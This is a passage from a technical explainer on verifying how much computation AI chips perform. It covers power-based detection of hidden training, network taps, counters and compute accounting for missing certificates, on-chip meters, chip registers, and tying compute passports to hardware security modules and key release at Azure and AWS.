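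These figures come from simulated power data, which Kimpson and colleagues could not test against measurements from a real facility. Other repetitive work, such as large batches of inference, can produce a similar rhythm, and a big enough battery between the chips and the meter could smooth it out. In the example cluster, the declared training of Model A would set off the detector constantly, so the 1,024 rented chips would need their own meter.

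### How many alerts would be right

Even an accurate classifier can produce mostly false alerts if hidden training is rare. Suppose a cloud company runs 10,000 jobs, of which 100 are hidden training runs. Assume that a check catches 99 per cent of these and wrongly flags 3 per cent of the other jobs. These error rates are assumptions, though they are close to what Rahman and Tajdari measured for 30-second windows. The check then produces

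100 × 0.99 = 99 true alerts

9,900 × 0.03 = 297 false alerts.

Only 99 of the 396 alerts are right, or one in four. Changing one assumption at a time gives very different results:

| Assumption changed | True alerts | False alerts | Share that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 297 | 25% |
| Only 10 hidden runs | about 10 | about 300 | 3% |
| Check catches only 43% | 43 | 297 | 13% |
| Check wrongly flags only 0.1% | 99 | about 10 | 91% |

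Reducing false alarms helps most, but if an inspector does this by raising the classifier's alert threshold, the classifier will miss more hidden training.

A regulator could not fairly punish anyone over an alert that has a one-in-four chance of being right, but it could use the alerts to decide which jobs to inspect. In the original example, inspectors would examine 396 jobs instead of 10,000, and the jobs they skipped would include only one hidden run. For each alert, they could re-run part of the job or ask the operator to explain it. Kimpson compares this to nuclear safeguards, where an anomaly leads to an investigation but does not prove a violation.

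The check can also distinguish only broad types of workload. Baker and colleagues point out that separating training from inference is not enough to enforce a rule against a particular kind of training or inference. The Singaporean customer's recommender system and a chatbot could both appear as inference, so neither of the 2026 classifiers would show whether the American exemption applies.

Power is an even weaker guide to how much computation a chip has done, which a regulator needs to know when adding up the cluster's total use. The energy per operation depends on the number format, the data and the chip's voltage, all of which the operator controls. Kimpson and colleagues found that, in the worst case, power readings from an A100 could not rule out hidden work equal to 116 per cent of the chip's full capacity in the declared number format. The figure can exceed 100 per cent because hidden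 work may use a faster format.

### Network taps between servers

A network tap copies the data passing through a cable, so it gives much more detail than a power reading. During training, a tap between servers could record the partial results that chips exchange at each step, along with any model weights, training data and GPU code that cross the network. An inspector could compare these with what the declared job should have produced.

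A tap between servers misses traffic among the eight GPUs inside each server. Baker and colleagues consider those links much harder to tap. The links between GPUs carry terabytes per second over Nvidia's proprietary connections, and the links to memory sit inside the same package as the chip, so a tap would require redesigning the hardware around the chip.

The traffic between servers is lighter but still enormous. At 100 gigabytes per second, the rough figure that Baker and colleagues use, a tap would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds. If each of the example cluster's 512 servers sent data at that rate for 90 days, the taps would collect

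512 × 0.1 terabytes × 7,776,000 ≈ 400 million terabytes.

No regulator would store that much, so the taps would have to keep a random sample. A one-in-a-million sample would be about 400 terabytes.

Confidential computing mode on recent GPUs is another obstacle because it encrypts the data that the taps are supposed to read. The operator would have to either give the keys to a secure machine that both sides trust, or leave the mode off during normal work and turn it on for occasional tests. A regulator who wanted both attested chips and readable traffic would have to resolve this conflict first.

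Even when the data is readable, nobody has a reliable way to match it to the declared code. The operator declares a program in an ordinary programming language. A compiler turns it into many small GPU programs, called kernels, which may differ between chips or settings. The tap records fragments of these kernels and long blocks of unlabelled numbers. Baker and colleagues outline two ways to match these records to the code. An inspector could work out from the declared code which kernels and data to expect, perhaps with a compiler that both sides trust, or try to reconstruct the code from the recorded traffic. Either way, the inspector has to show that the declared program explains all the traffic, because an undeclared job could be running alongside it. Sampling makes this harder because it leaves out most of the evidence.

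Taps on a data centre's outside links are closer to being practical. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a gateway that hashes everything entering or leaving the building and sends only the hashes to the verifier. The operator stores the original data, and when the verifier selects an item, the operator must submit it to a secure facility for checking. Optical splitters, which divide a beam of light without any electronics, let the operator see exactly what the verifier receives. If 0.1 per cent of the operator's records were false, checking 3,200 at random would have about a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one false record.

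Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a demonstration device would cost about as much as employing a few engineers for several months. The device would make it hard to send a secretly trained model out over the network, though it would not directly prevent the training inside the building. Someone would still have to watch the doors, because a person could carry the model out on a disk.

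## Showing that no chip time is missing

An operator can hide a training run by withholding the certificate that the chips signed for it. The certificates that the regulator does receive are all genuine, so checking them more closely won't reveal the missing one. The regulator needs a way to tell whether the set is complete.

### Four ways to notice a missing certificate

Baker and colleagues list four remedies, which a regulator could combine. All of them depend on the system software that issues the certificates, because a chip running without it produces no certificate that a regulator could find missing. One safeguard they suggest is an irreversible hardware counter that advances on every clock cycle the chip runs without properly signed firmware.

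The simplest remedy is a counter that can only go up. Each chip records how many certificates it has issued or started, perhaps by burning fuses. The verifier sends a nonce, and the system software signs it together with the current count. If the count is 57 and the operator has produced 55 certificates, two are missing. The count must be kept in non-volatile storage that only the system software can change, and the counter must be large enough that the operator can't wrap it around to zero. A count alone doesn't show how long the missing jobs ran, so the chip might store the certificates themselves.

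Alternatively, the chip could hold its certificates in ordinary memory, which loses its contents when the power goes off. The verifier then needs proof that the power stayed on. At start-up, the verifier could give the chip a password, encrypted so that the operator can't read it, and ask for it back later. A chip that no longer has the password has restarted and may have lost certificates. This method avoids special storage, but a power cut or repair would also erase the record. An honest operator would then have to explain the loss.

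In compute accounting, each certificate records how much chip time a job took, and the verifier compares the total with the time the chips had available. If the operator withholds a certificate, the verifier can tell how much chip time is missing. The verifier needs to know how many chips there are and how long they were running, and the chips need a clock that the operator can't distort by running them faster than normal.

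With offline licensing, a chip loses some or all of its function unless it receives confirmation that the verifier has its certificates. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024) describes a possible design for the licensing part. After a secure boot, the chip checks its memory for an unused licence, adds the licensed amount to its allowance, and subtracts from the allowance as it runs. According to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, a signature on the licence prevents forgery, a device number stops the operator from using one chip's licence on another, and a serial number that must increase with each new licence prevents reuse.

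The length of the licence limits how much work can go unreported. If licences lasted a week, the example cluster could do about 10²⁴ FLOP before its chips lost function. Shorter licences would reduce that figure but make the operator more dependent on whoever issues them. Ansari expects many states to refuse to give an outsider the power to switch off their chips. Baker and colleagues propose a compromise in which a few of the operator's own chips approve the licences. The verifier would monitor all communication with those chips and see each request, but could not block it.

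### The sum for the example cluster

Over 90 days, the 4,096 accelerators have

4,096 × 24 × 90 = 8,847,360 accelerator-hours

available, or about 1.27 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 40 per cent of peak. Suppose the certificates cover 8,000,000 hours. The other 847,360 hours, or 9.6 per cent, could hold

847,360 × 3,600 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Part of the gap may have an innocent cause, since chips break down, wait for repair and stand idle between jobs. The regulator therefore has to tolerate some missing time, and that tolerance determines how large a run can go undetected. The table shows the largest possible hidden run for three tolerances, depending on how efficiently the run uses the chips.

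| Missing time tolerated | Hidden run at 20% of peak | At 40% | At 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6.4 × 10²² FLOP | 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP | 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP |
| 5% | 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP | 6.4 × 10²³ FLOP | 9.6 × 10²³ FLOP |
| 10% | 6.4 × 10²³ FLOP | 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 1.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP |

The regulator can't observe the utilisation of a run it doesn't know about. Baker and colleagues say that utilisation ranges from below 1 per cent to around 90 per cent for AI chips in general, and that training commonly reaches about 50 per cent. A cautious regulator would assume a high figure.

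The largest run in the table is well below the European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, but an operator could also use hidden time to understate the training compute of a declared model. Model A's total of 1.06 × 10²⁵ FLOP is 6 × 10²³ above the threshold. At 40 per cent of peak, that excess takes about 417,000 chip-hours, or 4.7 per cent of the cluster's time. With a 5 per cent tolerance, the operator could omit the end of the training run from the certificates and report a model just under the threshold. To catch this, the regulator would have to hash the weights the operator sells and find that they match no certificate.

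The pattern of the missing hours also matters. The 847,360 hours could mean that 392 chips were unaccounted for over the whole 90 days, or that all 4,096 were for nearly nine days. Either pattern would be suspicious, because repairs should leave short gaps scattered across the cluster. An operator could imitate repairs by moving a hidden job from chip to chip, but that would make the job harder to run.

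A regulator could reduce the tolerance by asking for proof that chips were idle. Petrie and colleagues say the guarantee processor in their design could verify that a chip was idle or offline. An electricity meter on each server could also show whether the server was running. A broken chip may be unable to sign anything, so the operator might have to keep it for an inspector.

IAPS proposes a simpler form of accounting for cloud companies. Each company would calculate every customer's FLOP from its allocation logs and usage records, check that the total agrees with the hours it billed, and report twice a year. If it had not measured utilisation, it would use a default figure. Companies could start soon because they already keep these records, but the check relies on records that the company itself controls.

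### Slack inside declared jobs

Even if the certificates cover every hour, an operator might overstate how long a job took and run a second job in the spare time. A reliable record from the chips would show the second job. A verifier that doesn't trust the chips has to judge whether the declared work could reasonably have taken that long.

Baker and colleagues suggest crediting the operator only with the hours that an efficient version of the job would have taken:

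hours accounted for = declared FLOP / (peak FLOP per hour × best achievable utilisation)

Training Model A took 9.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or about 6.6 million chip-hours on 3,072 chips running at 40 per cent of peak. If the verifier believes that 50 per cent was achievable, it will accept only 5.3 million of those chip-hours as accounted for. The operator could have used the remaining 1.3 million for another 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, twice the amount in the earlier example of missing certificates.

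However, an operator that honestly reached only 40 per cent would have the same gap. If the verifier overestimates achievable utilisation, it will raise false alarms, and if it underestimates it, the operator could hide work. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier could help the operator run its job more efficiently. In a treaty between rivals, this would mean passing technology to the other side, though Baker and colleagues expect the gains to be limited.

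Repeated calculations create a similar problem. To save memory, training programs often discard intermediate results and calculate them again later. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of an operator that declares a run of 10²⁵ FLOP while the chips perform 1.5 × 10²⁵. Both figures can be correct, since the first leaves out the repeats. But if the verifier accepts 50 per cent extra as normal, an operator that repeats nothing could use the extra 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP for an undeclared run.

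The verifier could cap the ratio of performed to declared operations. Banning repeated operations would make the two figures equal, but Baker and colleagues warn that this would make training substantially less efficient. Running a finished model normally involves no repeats, so the cap would interfere little with that use. An operator could also pad its program with useless instructions, so someone has to inspect the code as well as the totals.

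### Meters on the chip

A meter inside the chip could count the work directly and sign the result. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* lists quantities the meter might count, including arithmetic operations, data sent to memory or other chips, energy and clock cycles. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* chooses clock cycles because all AI chips can count them and they are the closest measure of time in use. Clock cycles are less suitable for calculating total FLOP, because a chip also uses cycles while it waits for data.

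The cheapest meter to build would use counters that chips already have. According to Ansari, the H100 counts floating-point operations, instructions, memory accesses and traffic with other chips. Engineers use such counters to find faults and improve performance and have no reason to falsify their own readings, so the counters didn't need protection from the chip's owner. A hostile operator could try to alter the count through the firmware used to read it, before the chip signs the reading. Ansari considers these counters the weakest of three designs against an adversary and suggests them mainly for domestic rules where the operator cooperates.

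*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes putting thousands of small security blocks into each new chip. Each block controls an essential function, such as addition or routing data. It has an allowance of operations that starts at zero when the chip powers on, rises when the block receives a valid licence and falls by one with each operation. The block performs its function only while the allowance is above zero.

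To request a licence, a block generates a random 128-bit nonce and sends it out through the chip. The licensing authority signs a licence for that nonce, and the block checks the signature with a public key built into its circuits. The block holds no secret that an attacker could steal. One block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would use

10,000 × 40,000 = 400 million transistors,

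or about 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion in an H100.

The blocks are primarily an off-switch, but they could also support accounting, since the number of licences issued sets an upper limit on the work done. To use the chip without permission, an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. The attacker might instead look for a path through the chip that no block controls, so Petrie recommends auditing the layout. The scheme would also generate a lot of traffic, about 82 million licences a day for the example cluster, with 10,000 blocks per chip and two licences per block per day.

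Ansari's third design is the separate guarantee processor proposed by Petrie and colleagues. An enclosure around this processor and the AI chip is easier to protect than thousands of exposed blocks, but a successful attack on the processor would defeat the whole meter. As of April 2026, Ansari rated on-chip metering as still needing research and development.

### Adding up work across chips

FlexHEG receipts have to identify the source of each piece of work so that nobody counts it twice. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, each guarantee processor keeps a separate tally for every chip that has contributed to its data and sends all the tallies with its results. For each chip, the receiving processor keeps the higher of its own tally and the one it received, instead of adding them.

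Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends it back. The list that comes back shows 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B, for the correct total of 3,000. Each entry takes 28 bytes, so the list for all 4,096 accelerators would be only about 115 kilobytes.

Since the tallies travel with the data, they can also expose an operator that presents one long training run as several short ones. The operator might try to remove the tallies by taking partly trained weights out of the cluster and bringing them back disguised as training data. To prevent this, the processors would record a hash of all outside data, and the operator would need either an auditor to vouch for that data or proof that it had existed for some months. With a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP per run and a three-month delay, reaching 10²⁷ FLOP in stages would take at least 30 months.

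The tallies cover only chips that take part in the scheme. An operator could connect other chips and feed their results into the declared job, or divide one job between two supposedly separate clusters. Each cluster would train on its own share of the data, and a few compromised devices would pass the averaged gradients between them. One defence is to encrypt all traffic between chips and give the decryption keys only to registered chips. The list of registered chips would need regular updates, because operators often replace faulty parts in a large cluster.

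Encryption inside one data centre doesn't help if a customer splits a job among several cloud companies, none of which sees the total. IAPS suggests a shared database like those that banks use to detect fraud. The cloud companies would need a reliable way to recognise the same customer under different company names. Splitting a job is also getting easier. Ansari notes that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections.

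### A register of chips

All these calculations depend on the number of chips the operator lists. If the operator of the example cluster listed only 3,600 of its 4,096 accelerators and supplied certificates for all the time on those chips, no chip time would appear to be missing. The 496 unlisted chips could perform about 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP over the same period.

The regulator therefore needs a list of chips that doesn't come from the operator. A register could assign each chip an identity at the factory and record every sale, move and repair until the chip is destroyed. Ansari points out that fewer than two dozen plants made the most advanced chips in 2023, which makes it practical to start registering chips at the factory. Chips already sold are harder to include. Baker and colleagues suggest tracing the owners and locations of these chips where possible, and perhaps exempting people who own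 only a few.

Existing American records are not enough. IAPS explains that export filings show how many chips a company has received over time, but not how many are on site today. Only foreign data centres with a special approved status have to keep inventory logs and report on them twice a year.

Someone also has to compare the register with the hardware. In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to IAPS, the alleged scheme used dummy servers with copied labels and serial-number stickers to deceive inspectors after the real servers were gone. A dummy can't sign a nonce, so attestation would expose it. But a genuine chip could sign from another building, so the inspector would need to connect to the machine directly or check its location.

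A register can show that chips are missing but not where they went. Chips in an undeclared data centre will not appear in any passport. Baker and colleagues propose looking for such sites with whistleblowers, intelligence agencies, satellite images and information from companies that supply data-centre equipment. Each method has gaps. Satellites, for example, could miss a data centre that is underwater or inside an ordinary-looking building.

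Offline licensing could make hidden chips less useful, because they would stop working properly once their licences ran out. It would not affect older chips without the mechanism, or chips from a secret factory. An operator could also combine small amounts of computation from different places, such as unexplained idle time in a declared cluster and a few hundred chips elsewhere. To allow for this, Baker and colleagues suggest setting the limit for each kind of hidden use at half the overall limit.

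## Connecting the passport to hardware security modules

A compute passport scheme needs keys beyond those inside the chips. The verifier needs a key to sign its results, a regulator may want one to countersign them, and a model's owner needs one to keep the weights encrypted until an approved machine is ready to run them. Anyone who stole the verifier's key could forge passports for chips that don't exist. Data centres already protect similarly valuable keys with hardware security modules, and a passport scheme could use the same equipment.

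An HSM can't replace the attestation built into the chips. It uses its keys at the request of authorised software and receives no data about what a GPU is computing, so it will sign a false passport if the software sends one. Evidence about a GPU has to come from the GPU, which signs with a key it derives internally, as Gu and colleagues describe.

### Devices that hold keys

People use the term "HSM" for very different devices. The draft internet standard *Evidence Encoding for Hardware Security Modules* (Fiset, Ounsworth and colleagues, 2026) applies it to smartcards, USB tokens, TPMs, plug-in cards and rack-mounted machines.

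Data centres have traditionally kept their HSMs in a central cluster that servers reach over an encrypted network connection. *Azure Secure Hardware Architecture* (Kelly, 2025) notes that such clusters are hard to scale and impractical for some workloads. Cloud companies also rent out HSMs. According to Microsoft's survey, its Azure HSM services differ mainly in who shares the hardware and who administers it. Key Vault Premium shares a pool of HSMs among many customers, Managed HSM gives each customer an isolated cluster that Microsoft runs, and Cloud HSM gives the customer administrative control but leaves patching and maintenance to Microsoft.

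Other devices sit inside each server. Some new servers have their own HSM chip. A TPM on the motherboard records how the server started, and roots of trust on the circuit boards and inside individual chips check and measure firmware. The table shows what each device could contribute to a passport.

| Device | Could sign | Could store | Could count | Could observe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network-attached HSM | Finished passports | The verifier's key and model keys | Signatures it makes | Requests from servers |
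| Cloud HSM service | Finished passports | The same keys, in the cloud company's building | Signatures, through the service's logs | Requests from customers |
| HSM chip in a server | Passports issued on that server | Working copies of keys | Signatures, if its firmware supports this | Requests from that server |
| TPM | Reports on how the server started | A few keys for that server | Restarts | Boot measurements that software sends it |
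| Root of trust on a board | Firmware reports | Its own identity key | Restarts | The board's firmware |
| Root of trust in an accelerator | The accelerator's reports | The accelerator's identity key | Jobs or clock cycles, in proposed designs | Firmware, settings and any activity counters connected to it |

Only the last device is in a position to measure the accelerator's work directly. The others can protect or confirm what it reports.

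The counts that reveal missing certificates are safer on the accelerator than in an HSM. Many HSMs have a counter that is meant only to go up and could be used to number passports, and PKCS #11, the standard programming interface for HSMs, includes one. But Cryptsoft's *Cryptographic Token Interface Standard*, a copy of part of the standard, guarantees only that the counter rises each time a program reads it, "not necessarily by one", so a gap between passports 55 and 57 would not prove that 56 was missing. Thales' *Monotonic Counter Objects* describes a stricter counter that rises by exactly one, but the HSM's security officer can change its value, so an operator whose employee held that role could set it back. PKCS #11 has a flag that records whether anyone has ever reset the counter, so a regulator should ask for the flag as well as the number.

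### Releasing a model's key

HSMs and attestation already work together in secure key release, in which a key service hands over a protected key only to a machine that passes attestation. It suits a company that wants to run its model on someone else's hardware without letting the hardware's operator copy the weights. Nvidia's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* sets out a reference design:

1. The model's owner builds and signs the software image, encrypts the model, and places the key in a key management system with a policy for its release.
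2. The operator turns on confidential computing mode and starts a confidential virtual machine from the owner's image.
3. The verifier sends a fresh nonce. Software in the virtual machine collects evidence from the CPU and GPU, along with measurements of the virtual machine, and ties all of it to the nonce.
4. The verifier compares the evidence with its reference values and policy. It rejects old evidence, unexpected firmware, disabled security features, withdrawn certificates and GPUs in the wrong state.
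5. The key broker, the part of the key management system that handles requests, confirms who is asking and what the verifier decided.
6. The broker sends the key to the virtual machine over a secure channel.
7. The virtual machine decrypts the model in protected memory and starts serving customers.

The key management system can keep its keys in an HSM. The HSM then protects the model's key up to step 6, and confidential computing protects it afterwards. Asad and Grunseid add that the GPU does not release its own session keys until its attestation succeeds.

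In step 6, the broker has to be sure that the model's key reaches the machine that passed the check. The virtual machine can generate a key pair and put the public key, or its hash, in the free field of the CPU's signed report, which *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026) describes for AMD's processors. The broker then encrypts the model's key with that public key, and only the attested machine has the private key to decrypt it.

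The available software does not yet fully support every step. *EnclaveX* (2026) tested attestation for a confidential AI system on a server with Nvidia H200 GPUs. Trustee, the open-source verifier and key broker used in the test, did not fully support checking the H200's measurements. The system also needed a signing key that the key broker would normally supply after attestation, but the researchers installed it by hand for the benchmark. The test therefore measured how fast the parts ran but did not demonstrate the whole chain.

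### Release policies at Azure and AWS

The two largest cloud companies, Amazon and Microsoft, both offer key services that check attestation, but they hand over different things.

Azure releases the protected key itself to a virtual machine that passes attestation. The owner creates an exportable key in an HSM and attaches a policy, which is a list of claims and the values they must have. Microsoft's sample policy requires the machine to be a confidential virtual machine on a genuine AMD processor and to meet Azure's own standard for such machines. The virtual machine sends its evidence to Azure's attestation service, which returns a signed token containing the machine's public key. The machine then presents the token to the key service. If the token's claims match the policy, the service encrypts the protected key with the machine's public key and returns the encrypted key.

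Amazon Web Services (AWS) normally keeps the protected key and returns the result of using it. The model's owner encrypts the model with a data key, then encrypts the data key with a second key that stays in the AWS Key Management Service (KMS). To start the model, the virtual machine sends KMS the encrypted data key and a signed report from its NitroTPM, the TPM that AWS provides. According to AWS, KMS decrypts the data key and returns it encrypted with the public key in the report.

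The AWS policy checks platform configuration registers (PCRs), which hold a TPM's running hashes of the software that started the machine. AWS recommends checking registers 4 and 12 for an ordinary boot, or register 7 for secure boot. According to AWS's *Condition keys for NitroTPM*, if the policy requires a register value, KMS refuses any request that lacks a report. KMS also records the values in the customer's audit log.

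| | Azure | AWS |
|---|---|---|
| What the machine receives | The protected key | The result of using the protected key |
| What the policy checks | Claims in a token from Azure's attestation service | Boot registers in a report from NitroTPM |
| Comparison | Exact match only | Exact match, in AWS's examples |
| GPU evidence in the sample policy | None | None |
| How the owner could weaken the check | Change the policy, which the sample leaves unlocked | Leave the default policy, which gives the owner's account full access |

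The last row matters most for a regulator, because these services protect a key's owner against other people, and the owner can usually relax the rules. AWS's default policy would let the owner's account decrypt the model's key without attestation, even if another line of the policy required attestation. A regulator relying on such a policy would have to read all of it and make sure nobody could change it alone.

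Both services also check machines less often than the word "attestation" might suggest. An Azure token remains valid for eight hours, so a machine could pass the check in the morning and use the token in the afternoon. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* describes a system that addressed this by repeating the checks while the machines ran, since a report from start-up becomes outdated.

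### Making the passport a condition

A key broker that already checks a machine's firmware could also ask for a compute passport. Nvidia's version of the design for Kubernetes, a system that distributes programs across many servers, shows where the check would fit. The broker there consults an attestation service, a store of reference values and a policy before it releases anything. A policy for the key to Model A might require that:

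- the CPU, GPU and software evidence matches the reference values
- an approved verifier has signed a passport that lists every GPU in the machine
- the passport's period ended no more than seven days ago
- the passport leaves no more than 5 per cent of chip time unexplained
- the regulator has not withdrawn the passport.

The passport would have to come from an earlier period, because a job that has not started has no record. A new chip has no earlier period, so its first passport could just confirm its identity and its entry in the register.

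Neither cloud service could apply these conditions directly. Azure's policies only test whether a claim equals a given value, so they can't express "no more than seven days" or "no more than 5 per cent". A verifier would have to check these limits and issue a single claim, such as "passport valid". But a 2024 copy of Microsoft's *Secure Key Release feature with AKV and Azure Confidential Computing (ACC)* rules out attestation services other than Microsoft's, so an independent passport verifier could not supply that claim.

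On AWS, the owner could approve only a boot image that checks the passport and stops if it is invalid. The boot registers would then show that the machine started with that image. The image would need a fresh, signed response from the passport's verifier, because otherwise the operator could give it an old passport. A separate key broker would be simpler in both clouds, though AWS warns that anyone sending NitroTPM reports to an outside service must build the tools to check them.

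Requiring a passport before releasing a key works only if the operator needs the key. If a developer rents chips abroad to run a finished model, the operator of those chips can't run the model without the developer's key, so the developer can insist on a passport. But the operator of the example cluster trains Model A itself, so it could keep an unencrypted copy of the weights and ignore the key broker. Withholding a key also blocks only one model, while an expired chip licence would affect everything the chip runs. Secure key release is therefore a good way for customers and model owners to demand passports, but a weak way for a regulator to force one on a developer that owns its chips.

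As a side effect, the broker records which machine requested which key, and when, each time a protected model starts. A regulator could compare this log with the passport's list of jobs, but the log would not show how long a job ran or what the model did.

### When the verifier or HSM is down

Nvidia's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests* calls for the broker to refuse to release the key if it can't check a machine, which engineers call failing closed. Otherwise an operator could get the key by disconnecting the verifier. The table gives some of the tests the appendix lists for an operator to run before relying on the system, with a last row added for the passport.

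| Test | Expected result | Record to keep |
|---|---|---|
| An approved machine asks for a harmless test key | It receives the key after attestation | The verifier's decision and the release log |
| Someone changes a launch setting, such as the number of virtual CPUs | No key | A refusal that identifies the changed measurement |
| The GPU is not in confidential computing mode | No key | The reason for refusal |
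| A certificate or reference value is missing or out of date | Attestation fails, so no key | The verifier's error and the item concerned |
| The key management system or HSM is down | The job does not start | The type of error, key, request number and policy version |
| The passport is missing or out of date | No key | The passport's number and end date |

An outage would prevent a model from restarting but would not normally stop one that is already running, since its key is in protected memory. Large training runs restart fairly often because parts fail, so a long outage could halt one. A regulator who withdrew a passport would not interrupt the current job, for the same reason, unless the machine had to renew its permission regularly and erase the key if it couldn't.

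A scheme could soften outages with a grace period. If the passport service failed, brokers might accept the previous passport for one more day. The example cluster could perform

4,096 × 86,400 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 ≈ 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP

in that day, a little over 1 per cent of the European threshold. That is a modest risk for a single day, but an operator could create repeated "outages" by blocking its own network connection. The regulator could limit the total grace time per quarter, and use the error logs to separate genuine failures of the service from failures at one site. Running at least two verifiers and two HSMs in different places would reduce the need for any grace.

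### Signing and dating passports

The verifier's signing key is the most obvious one to put in an HSM. Anyone who breaks into a server could copy a key from its ordinary memory and go on forging passports elsewhere. If the key is in an HSM, an intruder can request signatures only while they have access to the server. The HSM's log would help investigators work out which passports to withdraw. Running the verifier's software in a confidential virtual machine, and letting only that software use the key, would also make the break-in harder.

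The evidence format that Fiset and colleagues propose allows several signatures on the same content, including countersignatures from outside parties. Each signature is separate, so a regulator can add one to a passport later without the first signer's help, but an attacker can also remove one without leaving a trace. A relying party should therefore decide in advance which signatures a passport must have, and reject any passport that is missing one of them.

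The countersigner can also timestamp the passport. The HSM's own clock is weak evidence if the operator can set it, and Fiset and colleagues advise caution about such clocks. An outside time-stamping service avoids this problem. It receives only the passport's hash, adds the time from its own clock and signs both.

A time stamp works well with a nonce, because the nonce sets the earliest time the passport could have been completed and the time stamp sets the latest. Suppose the regulator issues a random nonce at 12:00, and the time-stamping service signs the hash of the finished passport at 12:01. The passport contains the nonce, so if the regulator and the service are honest, it was completed between 12:00 and 12:01, although the measurements inside it could still be older.

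The countersigner could keep passports in a public or shared log so that nobody can quietly delete them. Microsoft already does something similar for firmware with its Code Transparency Services, which run inside confidential computing environments and keep a record that nobody can rewrite.

### Proving that a key is in an HSM

A signature looks the same whether its key is in an HSM or a file on a laptop. Key attestation lets others check where the key is held. The HSM signs a statement about the key, using a separate attestation key that the manufacturer has certified. Issuers of certain certificates, such as those for signing software, already have to make sure that the applicant's key is in an HSM.

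Fiset and colleagues define several claims about a key. Four of them are the most useful here:

| Claim | Value for the verifier's signing key | What a different value would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Local | True | Someone imported the key, so copies may exist elsewhere |
| Sensitive | True | The key could leave the HSM unencrypted |
| Extractable | False | Someone could export the key |
| Never extractable | True | The key was exportable at some time in the past |

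The last claim is needed because an operator could create an exportable key, save a copy and then switch off the export setting. The key would look safe from then on, but "never extractable" would still be false.

A model key used with Azure's release service would fail this test, because the service requires an exportable key. A passport scheme should therefore use separate keys for the two purposes.

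Microsoft's *Validate Azure Key Vault Managed HSM keys with key attestation* describes a working version. The customer downloads an attestation file for a key and runs a script that checks two certificate chains, one to the HSM's manufacturer, Marvell, and one to Microsoft. The second chain matters because a statement from Marvell alone could refer to any Marvell HSM. A regulator could ask the verifier for such a file before accepting its first passport, and again whenever the verifier replaced its key.

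Key attestation shows where a key is, but not who may use it.

### The signing load

If the verifier issued one passport per chip per minute, the example cluster would need

4,096 / 60 ≈ 68 signatures per second.

A modern HSM should handle this easily. According to Microsoft's survey, a single Marvell adapter can perform more than a million cryptographic operations per second. Some of those operations are probably faster than a P-384 signature, but the adapter would have enough capacity even if each signature took a thousand times as long as the average operation.

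The signing load is harder to handle if the key is in a distant HSM, if a cloud company limits or charges for requests, or if one regulator countersigns for many clusters. A million accelerators, each needing one signature per minute, would require almost 17,000 signatures per second. A hash tree, also called a Merkle tree, reduces this to one signature per minute for any number of chips.

To build one, the verifier hashes each passport. It then joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats the process until a single hash is left, called the root. For four passports with hashes H₁ to H₄, this gives

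H₁₂ = h(H₁, H₂)

H₃₄ = h(H₃, H₄)

root = h(H₁₂, H₃₄).

The HSM signs only the root. The holder of the first passport proves that it belongs to the tree by showing the passport, H₂ and H₃₄. A checker calculates H₁ from the passport, combines it with H₂, combines the result with H₃₄, and compares the final hash with the signed root. Any change to the passport would produce a different root.

The proof needs one hash for each level of the tree. Because 4,096 = 2¹², the example cluster's tree has 12 levels. A SHA-384 hash is 48 bytes, so the proof for each chip takes

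12 × 48 = 576 bytes.

| | A signature for every passport | One signed root per minute |
|---|---|---|
| Signatures in 90 days | About 531 million | 129,600 |
| Proof for each passport | A 96-byte signature | 576 bytes of hashes and a shared 96-byte signature |
| Longest wait for a signature | Almost none | About a minute |

With a million chips the tree would have 20 levels, and each proof would grow only to 960 bytes.

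Passports can also be missing from a tree without any sign of it in the root. To detect omissions, the regulator could give every registered chip a fixed place in the tree and require an entry there each minute, even if the entry only states that the chip sent no report. A customer could then check one chip's passport with 12 hashes, while the regulator could ask for all 4,096 entries and look for gaps. The verifier should also put different labels on passports and pairs of hashes before hashing them. Otherwise, someone might be able to present a pair of hashes from inside the tree as a passport.

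### An HSM in every Azure server

Microsoft has started putting an HSM chip it designed, the Azure Integrated HSM, into its servers. Kelly told the Hot Chips conference in 2025 that all new Azure servers would get one that year. The chip avoids both the delay of sending each request to a central cluster and the risk of releasing a key into a server's memory. Software can ask the chip to use a key but can't read the key. According to Microsoft's *Azure Integrated HSM Firmware*, each workload gets its own hardware-isolated partition, and a security processor on the chip checks the chip's firmware at start-up and reports on it over SPDM, the protocol that Nvidia's devices also use.

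The chip only caches keys, so Azure's central services still create and manage the long-term ones. According to Microsoft's documentation from May 2026, the local copies disappear when the virtual machine restarts. The chip can sign with the P-384 curve, so it could in principle sign passports in the same format as Nvidia's reports.

In April 2026 Microsoft published the chip's firmware and an independent audit, and announced plans to release the driver and other software through the Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares hardware designs. Outsiders can now check the firmware for flaws or hidden functions but, as with Caliptra, publication doesn't prove what a particular chip contains.

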